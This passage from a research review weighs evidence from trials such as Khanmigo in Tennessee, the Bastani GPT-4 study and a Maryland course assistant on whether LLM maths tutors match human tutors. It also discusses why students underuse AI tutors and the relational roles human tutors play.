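The third comparison comes from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the same university's publishing and exams organisation. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports that one AI tool in the study struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned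 that the evidence base for AI tutors is "lacking", while the UK government plans to provide them to disadvantaged students.

If the AI was largely accurate and still less effective, mistakes in the maths were not its main problem. The weakness Tes describes was in feedback, which is part of teaching, so it doesn't support the view that AI tutors fall short only in warmth or attention. An AI can produce the correct answer and still give a student poor advice about how to reach it. Tes describes this weakness in one tool, so it is unclear how far it applies to other products.

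### Compared with a class, a textbook or a written explanation

Most trials of LLM tutors compare them with something other than a human tutor. In the best-known favourable study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), Harvard physics students studied one topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in class. The class was a demanding comparison because experienced instructors ran it as active learning, in which students spend the time solving and discussing problems instead of listening to a lecture. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor. But the trial covered only two lessons, tested students immediately afterwards, and included only undergraduates at a very selective university. The AI tutor also let each student set the pace, while the class moved at one speed for everyone, so some of the gain may come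 from tutoring in general and not from this tutor in particular.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a much worse result with the same model in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. High-school maths students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 tutor with guardrails (instructions to give hints and withhold the answer), or only their textbook and notes. In the exam that followed, which they took without any help, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the guardrails group scored about the same as the textbook group. The guardrails removed the harm but, as Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) point out in *Turning Errors into Successes*, they added no learning. Asher and colleagues attribute the harm to students asking for answers and so skipping the struggle they would have learned from.

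In their own experiment, Asher and colleagues asked what an LLM tutor should do after a student makes a mistake. They recruited 400 American adults online who couldn't yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem. In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate in one side, and the task is to write an equation linking the lengths x and y. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Participants worked through three such problems and got one of four kinds of feedback:

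- the correct equation and nothing else;
- the correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram, the same for everyone;
- the general explanation plus two or three sentences about the participant's own error, which the model Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot;
- a chat in which the same model held back the answer and led the participant towards it with smaller questions.

Participants who used the chat corrected 64% of their errors during it. On later test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 SD higher than those who had read explanations. Explanations of a participant's own error were no better than general ones, and neither was reliably better than seeing the correct equation. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that the chat would take much longer and teach no more. It did take nearly twice as long, so some of the gain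 may come from the extra time. In a lesson of fixed length, a school would have to give up something else to fit the chat in, perhaps several more practice problems.

Participants found the chat more interesting, less frustrating and less demanding than the other kinds of feedback. This is almost the opposite of what the tutors in the Eedi trial described, although both systems questioned students in much the same style. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a newer model than the one behind LearnLM and may be better at judging when to stop. Adults paid $4 for a session of about twenty minutes may also be more patient than fourteen-year-olds in a maths lesson. Because the two studies differ in both model and participants, comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

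Gains on questions like the practice problems may not extend to harder ones. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study in which students used an AI tutor and had to answer several questions correctly in a row. They did better mainly on the easiest fraction questions, which were closest to their practice, and had no advantage on the more challenging ones.

| Trial | Model and year of trial | What comparison students got | Length | Test without the tutor | Motivation |
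|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | An active-learning class | Two lessons, one with the AI | Straight after; median gain more than double | More engaged and motivated |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | GPT-4, 2023 | Textbook and notes | Four sessions | Straight after; 17% lower | Did not notice learning less |
| Bastani and colleagues, with guardrails | GPT-4, 2023 | Textbook and notes | Four sessions | Straight after; no difference | Thought they had done better |
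| Asher and colleagues, chat | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026 | Written explanations | About 20 minutes | Same session; 0.24 SD higher | More interest, less frustration |

Asking students how well a tutor works can be misleading. The students in the Bastani rows overestimated how much the AI had helped them, so a satisfaction survey would have produced inflated ratings for both versions.

The successful LLM tutors shared some design choices. Kestin, Asher and the LearnLM team all gave the model the correct solution or a prepared explanation, so it could focus on the conversation. In the Eedi and Asher trials, the software also started the chat after the student submitted an answer, whereas most chatbots wait for a question. Asher and colleagues think this matters because students often abandon an assignment after a mistake, before asking for help. A human tutor in the room also starts the conversation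 when she sees a student stop writing.

### What better models would change

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models well behind the best ones of late 2026. Kestin and Bastani used GPT-4, and LearnLM was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the LearnLM team published its results, it already advised anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has released stronger models since. Findings about weak or unclear explanations, including the poor feedback that Tes reported, will probably become outdated first.

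LLM tutors might also close some of the relational gap. The human tutors in the Eedi trial had only the typed chat and their memory of earlier sessions to go on, and they still noticed when a student had had enough. Most of the signs were therefore in the text, where a better model could find them. A developer could also store a record of Sarah's earlier sessions so that the tutor could greet her. Tests of the teaching itself can't show whether students would value that from a program.

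But better explanations may help less than one would expect. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, a fairly recent model explained each participant's particular error, and this helped no more than a standard paragraph shown to everyone. If students were failing to learn because explanations didn't fit them, the tailored explanations should have made some difference. The fencing problems were simple, and tailoring may matter more on a harder topic. Still, the result agrees with VanLehn's finding that software helps most when it gets students to repair their own steps.

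A more capable model also wouldn't fix the problem that Bastani and colleagues found, which was that students learned less because they could get answers without working for them. A chatbot that solves every homework problem correctly makes this easier, so an ordinary chatbot could well harm learning more now than GPT-4 did in 2023.

### Tests a term later

None of these trials shows that students still knew the material weeks later. The Eedi trial came closest, with a single question at the start of the next unit. The LearnLM team acknowledge that their design could not show cumulative effects, because each student kept switching between human and AI sessions. They recommend giving each student one kind of support for months and then using an external standardised test. Eedi has announced two trials that partly do this. One, with Imagine Learning, will take place in American school districts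 during the 2026 academic year. The other will take place in the UK and use the STAR assessment to measure long-term gains.

Longer studies have so far been less encouraging than short ones. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long randomised experiment with about 450 undergraduates, some in person and some online. The tutor drew its answers from validated course material, which should have limited errors. It had no statistically significant effect on students' interest, confidence that they could succeed, engagement or achievement. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD, but would probably have detected one as large as Kestin's.

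*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by the same researcher. In one, a little AI-powered maths practice seemed to help struggling middle-school students. In the other, an AI assistant for college students reduced their engagement and lowered their grades. Grades build up over a whole course, so they reflect a loss of engagement that a test at the end of one session would miss.

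A trial of Google's Gemini Guided Learning in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.258 SD, more than three times the yearly gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD that Asher and colleagues cite from a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 American middle schools. The difference may be due more to the schools than to the software, since students in the two countries would have had very different help without an AI tutor. There is also a simpler explanation for the small effect in the Khanmigo trial: most students seldom used the tutor.

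## Do students use an AI tutor when nobody makes them?

The Khanmigo trial is the longest experiment so far with an LLM tutor in ordinary public schools, and its records include the messages students sent. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that provides online maths exercises and videos, built Khanmigo on GPT-4 after getting early access from OpenAI, according to WSB-TV. The chatbot replies with hints and questions rather than answers. Its use has grown from roughly 40,000 students in 2023 to nearly a million, according to the McGraw Prize's *Sal Khan*.

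### Two years in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in maths and already had a 25- to 40-minute remedial session every school day, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued with their usual mix of worksheets, small-group teaching and other maths software. Because the researchers assigned whole grades, the trial has 53 clusters, and its estimates are less precise than the number of students suggests.

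Sessions were on the timetable, so students did not have to choose to log on. Students in the Khan Academy grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, and those still in the remedial programme practised for 45 minutes a week in the second year. Both figures are far below the two hours or more scheduled, because schools cancelled sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences. But they are roughly what Khan Academy recommends, and attendance was 94% in both groups.

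Scores on the district's maths test rose by 0.02 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.08 SD in the second. For the two years together, the gain was 0.06 SD a year, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include students who caught up and left the remedial sessions, about two in five by the end. Dividing the second-year effect by the share of students still taking part gives 0.14 SD for a full year of participation.

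Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, thinks 0.14 is the number that matters. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he points out that 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software with the comparison students, so the trial measured what Khan Academy adds to that. This is a fair point, but 0.14 is weaker evidence than he suggests. It comes from the better of the two years, and the same calculation over both years gives 0.09. He also describes it as the result for students who stayed all year, but Oreopoulos and Low deliberately avoided comparing only those students, because students leave the programme when they improve and the ones who remain are those it helped least. The calculation assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they kept some, 0.14 is too high.

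The test may also overstate the programme's effect. Khan Academy uses students' scores on the district test to choose their exercises, so the practice may fit that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which Khan Academy does not use to choose exercises.

Even so, the programme cost only about $15 per student per year because the district was already paying the staff, whereas Saga's human tutors cost several thousand dollars. The gain is about half the 0.16 SD that Kraft and colleagues expect from a large human tutoring programme, though the two figures come from different tests and comparison groups.

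### Was it the practice or the AI?

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to practice. They compare their result with *Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World* (2026), in which Eames, Brunskill and colleagues used differences between classrooms to estimate how much students learn from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. That study found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee students gained 0.0072 SD per hour, which is between those two figures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor could have added nothing or doubled what students learned per hour.

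Within the Khan Academy grades, students who mastered more skills each week made larger gains, while the number of chats predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against chatting than it looks, because students may chat more when they are stuck, and if a chat helped a student master a skill, the analysis would attribute the gain to the skill and not the chat.

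Students' low use of the tutor is better evidence, since a tutor they rarely consult can't account for much of their learning. Barshay's *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (2026) concludes that Khanmigo "didn't add anything". The trial can't establish that, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

### What students typed

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to about 100,000 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. When students did write after a mistake, they typically sent three messages, so low use was due more to how rarely they wrote than to how little they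 wrote each time.

| What the message contained | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as "Help me solve this" | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

One student asked Khanmigo what "perpendicular" meant. Another asked for an essay on the history of pizza. A third told it to give the answer, saying the problem was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it. Bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types only "48" may be disengaged, but Khanmigo asks short questions, so a cooperative student would also answer briefly.

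Among students still in the remedial sessions, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes between autumn and spring of the second year, while the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week. The school could make students practise, but talking to the tutor remained optional, and most didn't do it.

### Why a tutor that waits goes unused

Sal Khan said Khanmigo was "a non-event" for "a lot of students" in an interview for Barnum's *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan* (2026). He compared it to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for students to ask for help. He said some would, but most wouldn't.

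To ask for help, a student has to notice a gap in their understanding, decide that closing it is worth the trouble, and put it into words. Ruben knows that 2.8 is wrong but doesn't know which line to ask about. The students who most need help are often least able to say what they don't understand.

Other students could ask for help but choose not to. Oreopoulos and Low point to research on why people put off things that would benefit them later. A chat slows the student down now, but the benefit is uncertain and comes weeks later on a test. Stopping to chat hardly seems worth it for one mistake, and the student makes that decision again at every mistake. Habit also plays a part, since a student who has done fifty exercises without opening the chat will probably do the next one the same way.

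Barshay describes students who did ask for help. Many tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer, and largely stopped using it when it responded with questions. Bastani and colleagues found the kind of help they wanted to be harmful. So a tutor that starts the conversation might reach Ruben, but it won't necessarily win over a student who has tried it and would rather have the answer.

### Khanmigo opens by itself

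On 29 January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, even after they made mistakes. Dan Meyer, a critic of AI tutors, notes in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* that some people began to ask why such a valuable tool had to be put in front of students ever more aggressively.

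Khan Academy then rebuilt the tutor more thoroughly. Barshay describes how Khanmigo is now part of the exercise page. If a student asks for help before attempting a problem, it offers little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that it now also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still ignore it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* says that the tutor also receives data on which earlier skills the student has mastered. It reports that some of the changes are working well and others need improvement.

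Khan also plans to let students who correct a mistake with Khanmigo's help count the new attempt as one of the five correct answers they need. This would probably increase use more than a window that opens by itself, because it rewards students for talking to the tutor. It could also encourage them to click through the conversation for the credit. All the district partners have the redesigned version this school year, so there isn't yet a full year of test scores for it.

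The closest evidence comes from the experiment behind the fraction results that FutureEd described. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment, which involved more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district. The researchers built their own maths practice program, and in some versions an AI tutor opened automatically after a mistake. Without the AI, students saw a worked solution, which they could easily skim. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. A week later, they did slightly better on a test without the AI, though Oreopoulos and Low call the estimate imprecise. The AI practice took place in a single class, so the result shows that students will work with a tutor that steps in during a structured lesson, but not whether they would still accept the interruptions months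 later.

### The 5 percent problem

Low use was a problem for education software long before LLMs. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt pointed out that the strongest results for maths platforms often come from the small minority of students who use them as much as recommended. Most of these students are not struggling, and their gains may be due more to who they are than to the software. Eames and colleagues found that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year, and that weaker students gain less from each hour. Younger children also made little use of an AI literacy platform studied in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). They used it for only minutes a week, although their schools set aside time for it.

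In Tennessee, compulsory sessions largely solved the problem of students practicing too little, and students reached about the recommended half hour. Within those sessions, however, they still underused the tutor.

Goblins, an AI maths tutor for middle schools, looks at first like an exception. It is the more encouraging of two projects by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland that Barshay compares. Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered it to 6,000 students in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could type, draw on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in English, Spanish or other languages. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

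That difference is a correlation. Students who did more problems may have been keener on maths, and teachers decided who got the problems. The difference is also suspiciously large. According to Goblins, two problems take about five minutes, so fifty problems over the year take about two hours. At the rates that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy, two hours would raise scores by 0.01 to 0.02 SD. Many students in the group did more than the minimum, and Goblins may teach more per minute, but selection probably explains a good part of the gap. The company still presents the result as an effect of its product.

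The finding about use is more interesting, but it depends on a low threshold. Only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, close to Holt's 5%. Liu's study suggests that many more students will do a small amount when a teacher assigns it, and perhaps when they can speak instead of typing. A randomised trial could test whether that small amount is enough, and the nonprofit that commissioned the study hopes to fund one. Such trials are still scarce. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, only 20 of which gave strong causal evidence.

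### A university assistant that few students opened

Liu's other study was randomised. Before the University of Maryland gave its AI assistant to all 40,000 students, the provost asked him to test it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors added the assistant to their course websites, and the others taught without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected.

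Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course, and 0.29 SD lower across all courses, though this second estimate is less certain. In the same-course comparisons, students with the assistant were also active on the course website on fewer days (a drop of 0.51 SD), and their recorded participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the paper, reports an estimated loss in grades more than twice as large for students whose parents didn't go to college. Almost three quarters of requests to the assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% sought feedback on the student's own work.

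Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, disputes the obvious explanation for these losses, that the assistant replaced work students would otherwise have done. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Most courses had essentially no use. He argues that so little use can't plausibly have caused such large losses.

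If the whole drop of 0.29 SD came from the 15% of students who used the assistant, each of them would have lost about 1.9 SD. That loss would be about as large as the gain Bloom reported from tutoring, yet many of these students opened the chatbot only once. Something else must explain most of the difference. One possibility is chance, since each group had only fifteen instructors, who set their own grades and online activities. Liu and colleagues suggest taking account of the wider use of AI at the university. An official assistant might make students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework, though the trial did not test this.

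The trial is therefore good evidence that few students will use an assistant that merely appears on a course website, but poor evidence that AI tutoring harms them. The assistant was also a weak tutor. Instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it, but only two had this mode switched on at the end of term.

### A missing person or a badly fitted tool?

Two explanations for why students don't use these tools call for different remedies. One is that software can't replace a person who expects the student to try. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be "the key ingredient". The other is that schools and developers made the tool optional and didn't reward students for using it.

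In Khan's picture of someone waiting at the back of the class, most students ignore a human, which favours the second explanation. The Tennessee students worked in groups of four to eight with an adult in the room, and the adult's presence alone did not get them talking to Khanmigo. Their sessions with Khanmigo were timetabled, as they would be with a high-impact tutor, but for most of the trial Khanmigo didn't start the conversation.

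Software can also contact students first. *Let's Chat* (2026) reports an experiment in large undergraduate courses with a chatbot that was much simpler than an LLM but sent messages to students. Their final grades rose, and they used academic support such as tutoring more. Students mostly left the Maryland assistant unopened, although it was far more capable.

But a better fit has not yet solved the problem. When Khanmigo began to open by itself in January, students wrote to it no more often than before. That was a mild change, because the window opened when the page loaded rather than after a mistake, and students had already formed their habits by the middle of the year. The redesigned version is a stronger test. If students answer it seriously after their mistakes, poor fit was much of the problem. If they type "idk" until it goes away, it becomes more likely that they need a person, although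 they might also do this because they find the tutor's questions tedious. Neither result would settle the matter, because Khan Academy has changed only the software. Measuring what a person adds requires a trial in which all students get the same software and lesson, but only some have a person who follows up with them.

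## What do human tutors do besides explaining the subject?

Oreopoulos and Low's phrase "human attention" covers seven relational functions: accountability, initiative, reading the student's mood, encouragement, care, knowledge of the student built up over months, and links to teachers and family. Software may be able to copy some of these and not others, so they are worth studying separately, which researchers have rarely done.

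### Why people keep going

Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory starts from three needs. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung et al., 2025) defines autonomy as feeling that one's behaviour is one's own choice, competence as feeling effective and able to reach goals, and relatedness as feeling connected to others. People whose surroundings meet these needs are more likely to adopt a goal as their own and stick with it. The theory also places motives along a line. At one end, a student does algebra to avoid getting into trouble. Further along, he does it to avoid shame, then because he wants to be an electrician, and at the far end because he enjoys it. Motives near the first end tend to fade once the pressure stops.

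Software can make a student feel competent with a well-judged hint and give him some autonomy with a choice of exercises. Relatedness seems harder for software to provide, though self-determination theory leaves open whether the student must be connected to a person or only has to feel connected.

The second theory grew out of a problem much like Khanmigo's. Many people who start an online programme for depression or weight loss soon stop using it, but more of them continue if a coach phones or emails. Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) tried to explain why in *Supportive Accountability*. They define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify what one did or failed to do. In their model, this expectation keeps people going if they see the coach as trustworthy, well-meaning and competent. Otherwise it can backfire, because people who feel controlled tend to resist.

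The model applies easily to tutoring. The coach should agree expectations with the student in advance, because someone who learns only afterwards that he has to explain himself will defend what he did instead of thinking about it. She should ask about things he controls, so "did you do the three practice sets?" is better than "did you get a B?" She should explain why she is keeping track, and ease off once he is managing, since further checking may suggest that she doubts him. Strongly self-motivated people may need no coach, which would fit the small minority of students who use maths platforms as recommended without being asked.

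Mohr and colleagues based their model on organisational psychology, motivation research and laboratory studies of online communication, and called it their "best guess". Later work has only partly tested it. Kwok and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of digital health programmes with human support, 22 of which used the model. Of those 22, 21 included some form of accountability, but 14 described no attempt to create a bond between coach and user, and only four explained how the coach would earn trust. So the idea that accountability depends on goodwill has had little testing. Only six of the 36 studies involved young people.

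The broader claim that human support keeps people engaged has better evidence. *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions*, a 2025 trial report on depressed college students, cites a review of 208 studies in which supported programmes had higher engagement than self-guided ones. It also cites evidence that coaching by peers raises engagement as much as coaching by licensed clinicians. If the same holds in schools, the adult who follows up with Ruben doesn't need to be good at algebra.

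### Expecting the student and making the first move

A tutor can hold a student accountable just by mentioning that he missed Thursday's session. He knows that she will notice if he stays away and that he'll have to give her an explanation. Asking whether he is over his cold shows that she noticed his absence and doesn't threaten him. A letter about detention would also hold him accountable, but without the goodwill that the model requires.

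*The Impact of High-Impact Tutoring on Student Attendance* (Lee, Loeb and Robinson, 2025) compared the same students in Washington, DC on days with and without a scheduled session. Students were 1.2 percentage points (7%) less likely to be absent from school on tutoring days. Because the study compared students with themselves, the difference can't be explained by tutored students being keener than others. The comparison can't show why they came, which might have been because of the tutor's expectations, the company, or the relief of finally understanding some maths.

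Human tutors take initiative during the session. Asking for help takes several steps, as the Tennessee students showed, and a tutor who comes over uninvited removes most of them. When Ruben stops writing, his tutor asks him to read out his last line. The National Student Support Accelerator reports that tutors with several students often give more attention to the lower-achieving ones, so they don't only help the students who speak up.

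Software can also start a conversation, as the chats in the Eedi and Asher trials did after a wrong answer. But a wrong answer is easy to detect, and a program has much less to react to when a student writes nothing for five minutes or copies a correct answer from a friend. Students can also ignore a program without the awkwardness of ignoring an adult standing at their desk. When Khanmigo's window opened by itself, they carried on as before. The effect of starting a conversation may therefore depend partly on whether students feel accountable to the tutor, and a program that starts one without that accountability may only interrupt them.

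### Mood, pace and mistakes

A question that helps a curious student can drive away a tired one. A tutor who sees a student slumping can shorten the exercise, give them an easy win, or leave a point for a later session. Responding to students' moods was the most common reason for tutors to change LearnLM's messages in the Eedi trial. If reading mood matters, students who are getting frustrated should benefit most, abandoning fewer problems halfway. Students in good spirits should do about as well with a tutor who never adjusts.

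The classic work on encouragement is *The Wisdom of Practice* (2002) by the psychologists Mark Lepper and Maria Woolverton. It summarises their research on expert tutors teaching maths to primary-school children. The best tutors seldom told a child outright that an answer was wrong. Instead, they asked a question that revealed the mistake and let the child fix it. They also tended to warn children beforehand when a problem was hard. Children could then blame the problem if they failed and take the credit if they succeeded.

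This matters because students draw conclusions about themselves from their mistakes. Ruben blames his wrong answer, 2.8, on being no good at maths. His tutor reminds him that he once said the same about fractions, which suggests instead that he finds new topics hard at first and then gets them. He can't easily dismiss that evidence. The effect would probably show less on the current problem than in whether he tries another one and whether he picks something harder.

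Lepper and Woolverton observed a small number of tutors. Their work shows what good tutors do, but it doesn't show which of those habits help children learn. Some of the habits are also easy to program. LLM tutors already withhold answers and ask leading questions, and any of them could say that the next problem is hard.

Simple praise probably isn't what makes human tutors effective, because software can easily supply it and there is reason to doubt that it does much. In *The Power of Personalized Attention*, Hsieh, Gormley and colleagues (2026) transcribed 16,629 online reading sessions with children in kindergarten to second grade. More than three quarters of the remarks that their software classed as teaching were brief praise such as "good job". According to Mohr and colleagues, positive feedback consistently strengthens adults' own motivation but not children's, and praise that feels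 controlling can weaken it.

### Being liked and being known

Care is the hardest function to define. In terms of self-determination theory, it meets the need for relatedness. A student comes partly to see a tutor who is pleased to see him, and he can be wrong in front of her without much embarrassment. Chalkbeat (2024) describes tutors in Washington who joke and play chess with a 12-year-old. Noughts and crosses came up in a quarter of the one-to-one reading sessions that Hsieh and colleagues transcribed. The child played against the tutor, who might advise him where not to go or complain, "It's hard to beat you." Children tutored in pairs usually played each other.

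None of this shows that care has any effect, but one large experiment comes close. The Behavioural Insights Team (2022), a British research company, tested a five-minute online quiz in a trial of 701 tutors and 8,922 pupils at four tutoring organisations in England. Tutors and pupils answered questions about their interests, then saw five things they had in common. For the next five weeks, tutors got reminders of these and suggestions for bringing them up. Attendance was 4.2 percentage points higher with the quiz (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8), according to the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial. The Behavioural Insights Team says pupils attended about half a session more in every 15-hour block of tutoring.

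Two of the four organisations in the quiz trial saw almost no effect, and the 2.6-point gain for disadvantaged pupils was borderline statistically significant. Only 21% of tutors completed every part, so fuller delivery might have a larger effect. The trial also took place in 2021, when Covid had badly disrupted school attendance. Still, it was a randomised test of a relational function. In the other two trials in the series, teaching 1,144 tutors general strategies for building relationships made no difference to attendance, and neither did rewording the reminder emails sent to 4,463 pupils, who opened only about a quarter of them. The Behavioural Insights Team had ranked the quiz last in its predictions.

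Tutors who took part explained the effect by saying that pupils got on with them better and that they could build sessions around what the pupils liked. An LLM tutor could also build sessions around a pupil's interests after the same five-minute quiz. Getting on better with pupils through shared interests would be more awkward, because an LLM would have to lie to claim that it supports the same football team. The National Student Support Accelerator reports that the effect was stronger for in-person than for remote tutoring, which also suggests that the pupil's sense of the other person played a part.

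A tutor who has taught a student for months doesn't have to work out at each session what the student can do, and she knows, for example, that his long silences mean he is thinking. Working together for that long may also affect how tutor and student regard each other. Mohr and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people who communicate only by text form warm impressions of each other if they expect further contact, and much less warm ones if they don't.

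High-impact tutoring programmes require a consistent tutor, but the evidence for this feature is thin. Kraft and colleagues had too few trials to test it. A policy summary of the Washington study, published by EdWorkingPapers, says only that consistency and relationships "seem to matter". A good test would change some students' tutors halfway through the year and give some of the new tutors full notes on each student. If students whose new tutors had notes did as well as those who kept their tutor, then consistency mattered because of the information the tutor had, which a program can store. If their attendance began to fall despite the notes, they had been coming because of their original tutor.

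### One student or two

The reading sessions also give the best measurements of how much of a tutor's attention each child gets. They come from a trial of OnYourMark, a programme in which children in Texas met a tutor online for 20 minutes, four times a week. The researchers randomly assigned children to one-to-one tutoring, tutoring in pairs, or no tutoring. *The Effects of Virtual Tutoring on Young Readers* (Robinson, Pollard and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of only 0.05 SD. One-to-one tutoring produced larger gains, especially among the weakest readers (0.15 SD), while children tutored in pairs did no better than children without a tutor.

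Pairs and single students differed in who the tutor was talking to, but they had nearly the same number of sessions, about the same amount of teaching talk, and the same tutor in 89% of sessions.

| Share of the tutor's remarks that were teaching and addressed to | Child alone with tutor | Each child in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| That child | 65% | 21% |
| Both children | – | 23% |
| The other child | – | 21% |

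A child tutored alone therefore got about three times as much individual teaching as a child in a pair. If remarks to both children count in full, the child in a pair got 44% and the advantage shrinks to one and a half times. Loeb and Robinson's "more than twice" is a fair figure between these two estimates. The pattern was similar for relationship building, which Hsieh and colleagues defined as motivating praise, personal connections, affection and having fun together. A child in a pair got about a third as much of it individually, or two thirds as much if shared remarks count.

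These figures come from software that sorted the tutors' words, and it was less reliable at recognising kinds of relationship building than at spotting teaching. The researchers left out what the children said because the recordings were too noisy. Since the pairs lost both teaching and relationship building, either loss could have hurt them. Tutors spent about six minutes of a typical session talking about reading and less than one on the relationship, but that brief relationship building may have been why a six-year-old put up with the rest of the session. We can't rule that out from the transcripts.

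### Teachers and families

Tutors can talk to a student's teachers and parents. If a tutor tells the maths teacher that Ruben keeps adding unlike terms, the teacher knows to watch for that mistake. This is close to instruction, and the National Student Support Accelerator reports that students tend to gain more when tutoring follows the class curriculum. A tutor can also tell Ruben's mother that he solved five equations in a row, which gives her a reason to get him out of bed on Thursday and can influence him through someone whose opinion of him he cares about.

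According to the same summary, children whose families were one standard deviation more engaged with a reading programme received about ten more hours of tutoring. That is a large difference, but it is a correlation, and parents who answer a tutor's messages are probably also more likely to get their children to school on time. An experiment that randomly assigned tutors to contact some families and not others would better test whether contact increases tutoring hours. The National Student Support Accelerator suggests that AI could translate between schools and families, which would remove one obstacle to engagement.

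### Do good relationships cause learning or follow from it?

Much of the confidence that tutor relationships matter comes from the large body of research on classroom teachers. *The influence of affective teacher-student relationships on students' school engagement and achievement* (Roorda, Koomen and colleagues, 2011) combined 99 studies. Warm relationships had medium to large associations with students' engagement and small to medium ones with their achievement, though some of these associations shrank after corrections for weak methods. An update, *Affective Teacher–Student Relationships and Students' Engagement and Achievement* (2017), covered 189 studies and about 249,000 students, and treated engagement as the step between relationships and achievement.

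The newest synthesis, *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues, 2025), combines 24 earlier meta-analyses covering more than two million students. Good relationships were associated with better results in all eight groups of outcomes, which included achievement, motivation, behaviour and well-being. The association was about equally strong in each group.

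That evenness could mean that a good relationship helps with everything, or that children who are doing well get on better with their teachers. A student who starts passing tests has more reason to like maths lessons, and teachers find it easier to warm to him. A calm home also helps with both schoolwork and relationships with teachers. Studies that follow students over time partly address this problem. Di Lisio, Halty and colleagues (2025) reviewed such studies in *The longitudinal associations between teacher-student relationships and school outcomes* and concluded that better relationships can protect students against disengagement and underachievement. But a good relationship at the start of a study may already reflect how well the student was doing before it began.

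There is much less evidence on tutoring, but it is more informative here, and it is mixed. Saga's students learned a good deal more maths without reporting stronger relationships with adults. The weaker bonds of online tutoring don't seem to reduce learning either, since the National Student Support Accelerator finds similar gains online and in person. But it also cites a study in which girls with female tutors earned higher maths grades and became much more interested in science and technology than girls with male tutors, mainly when they met in person.

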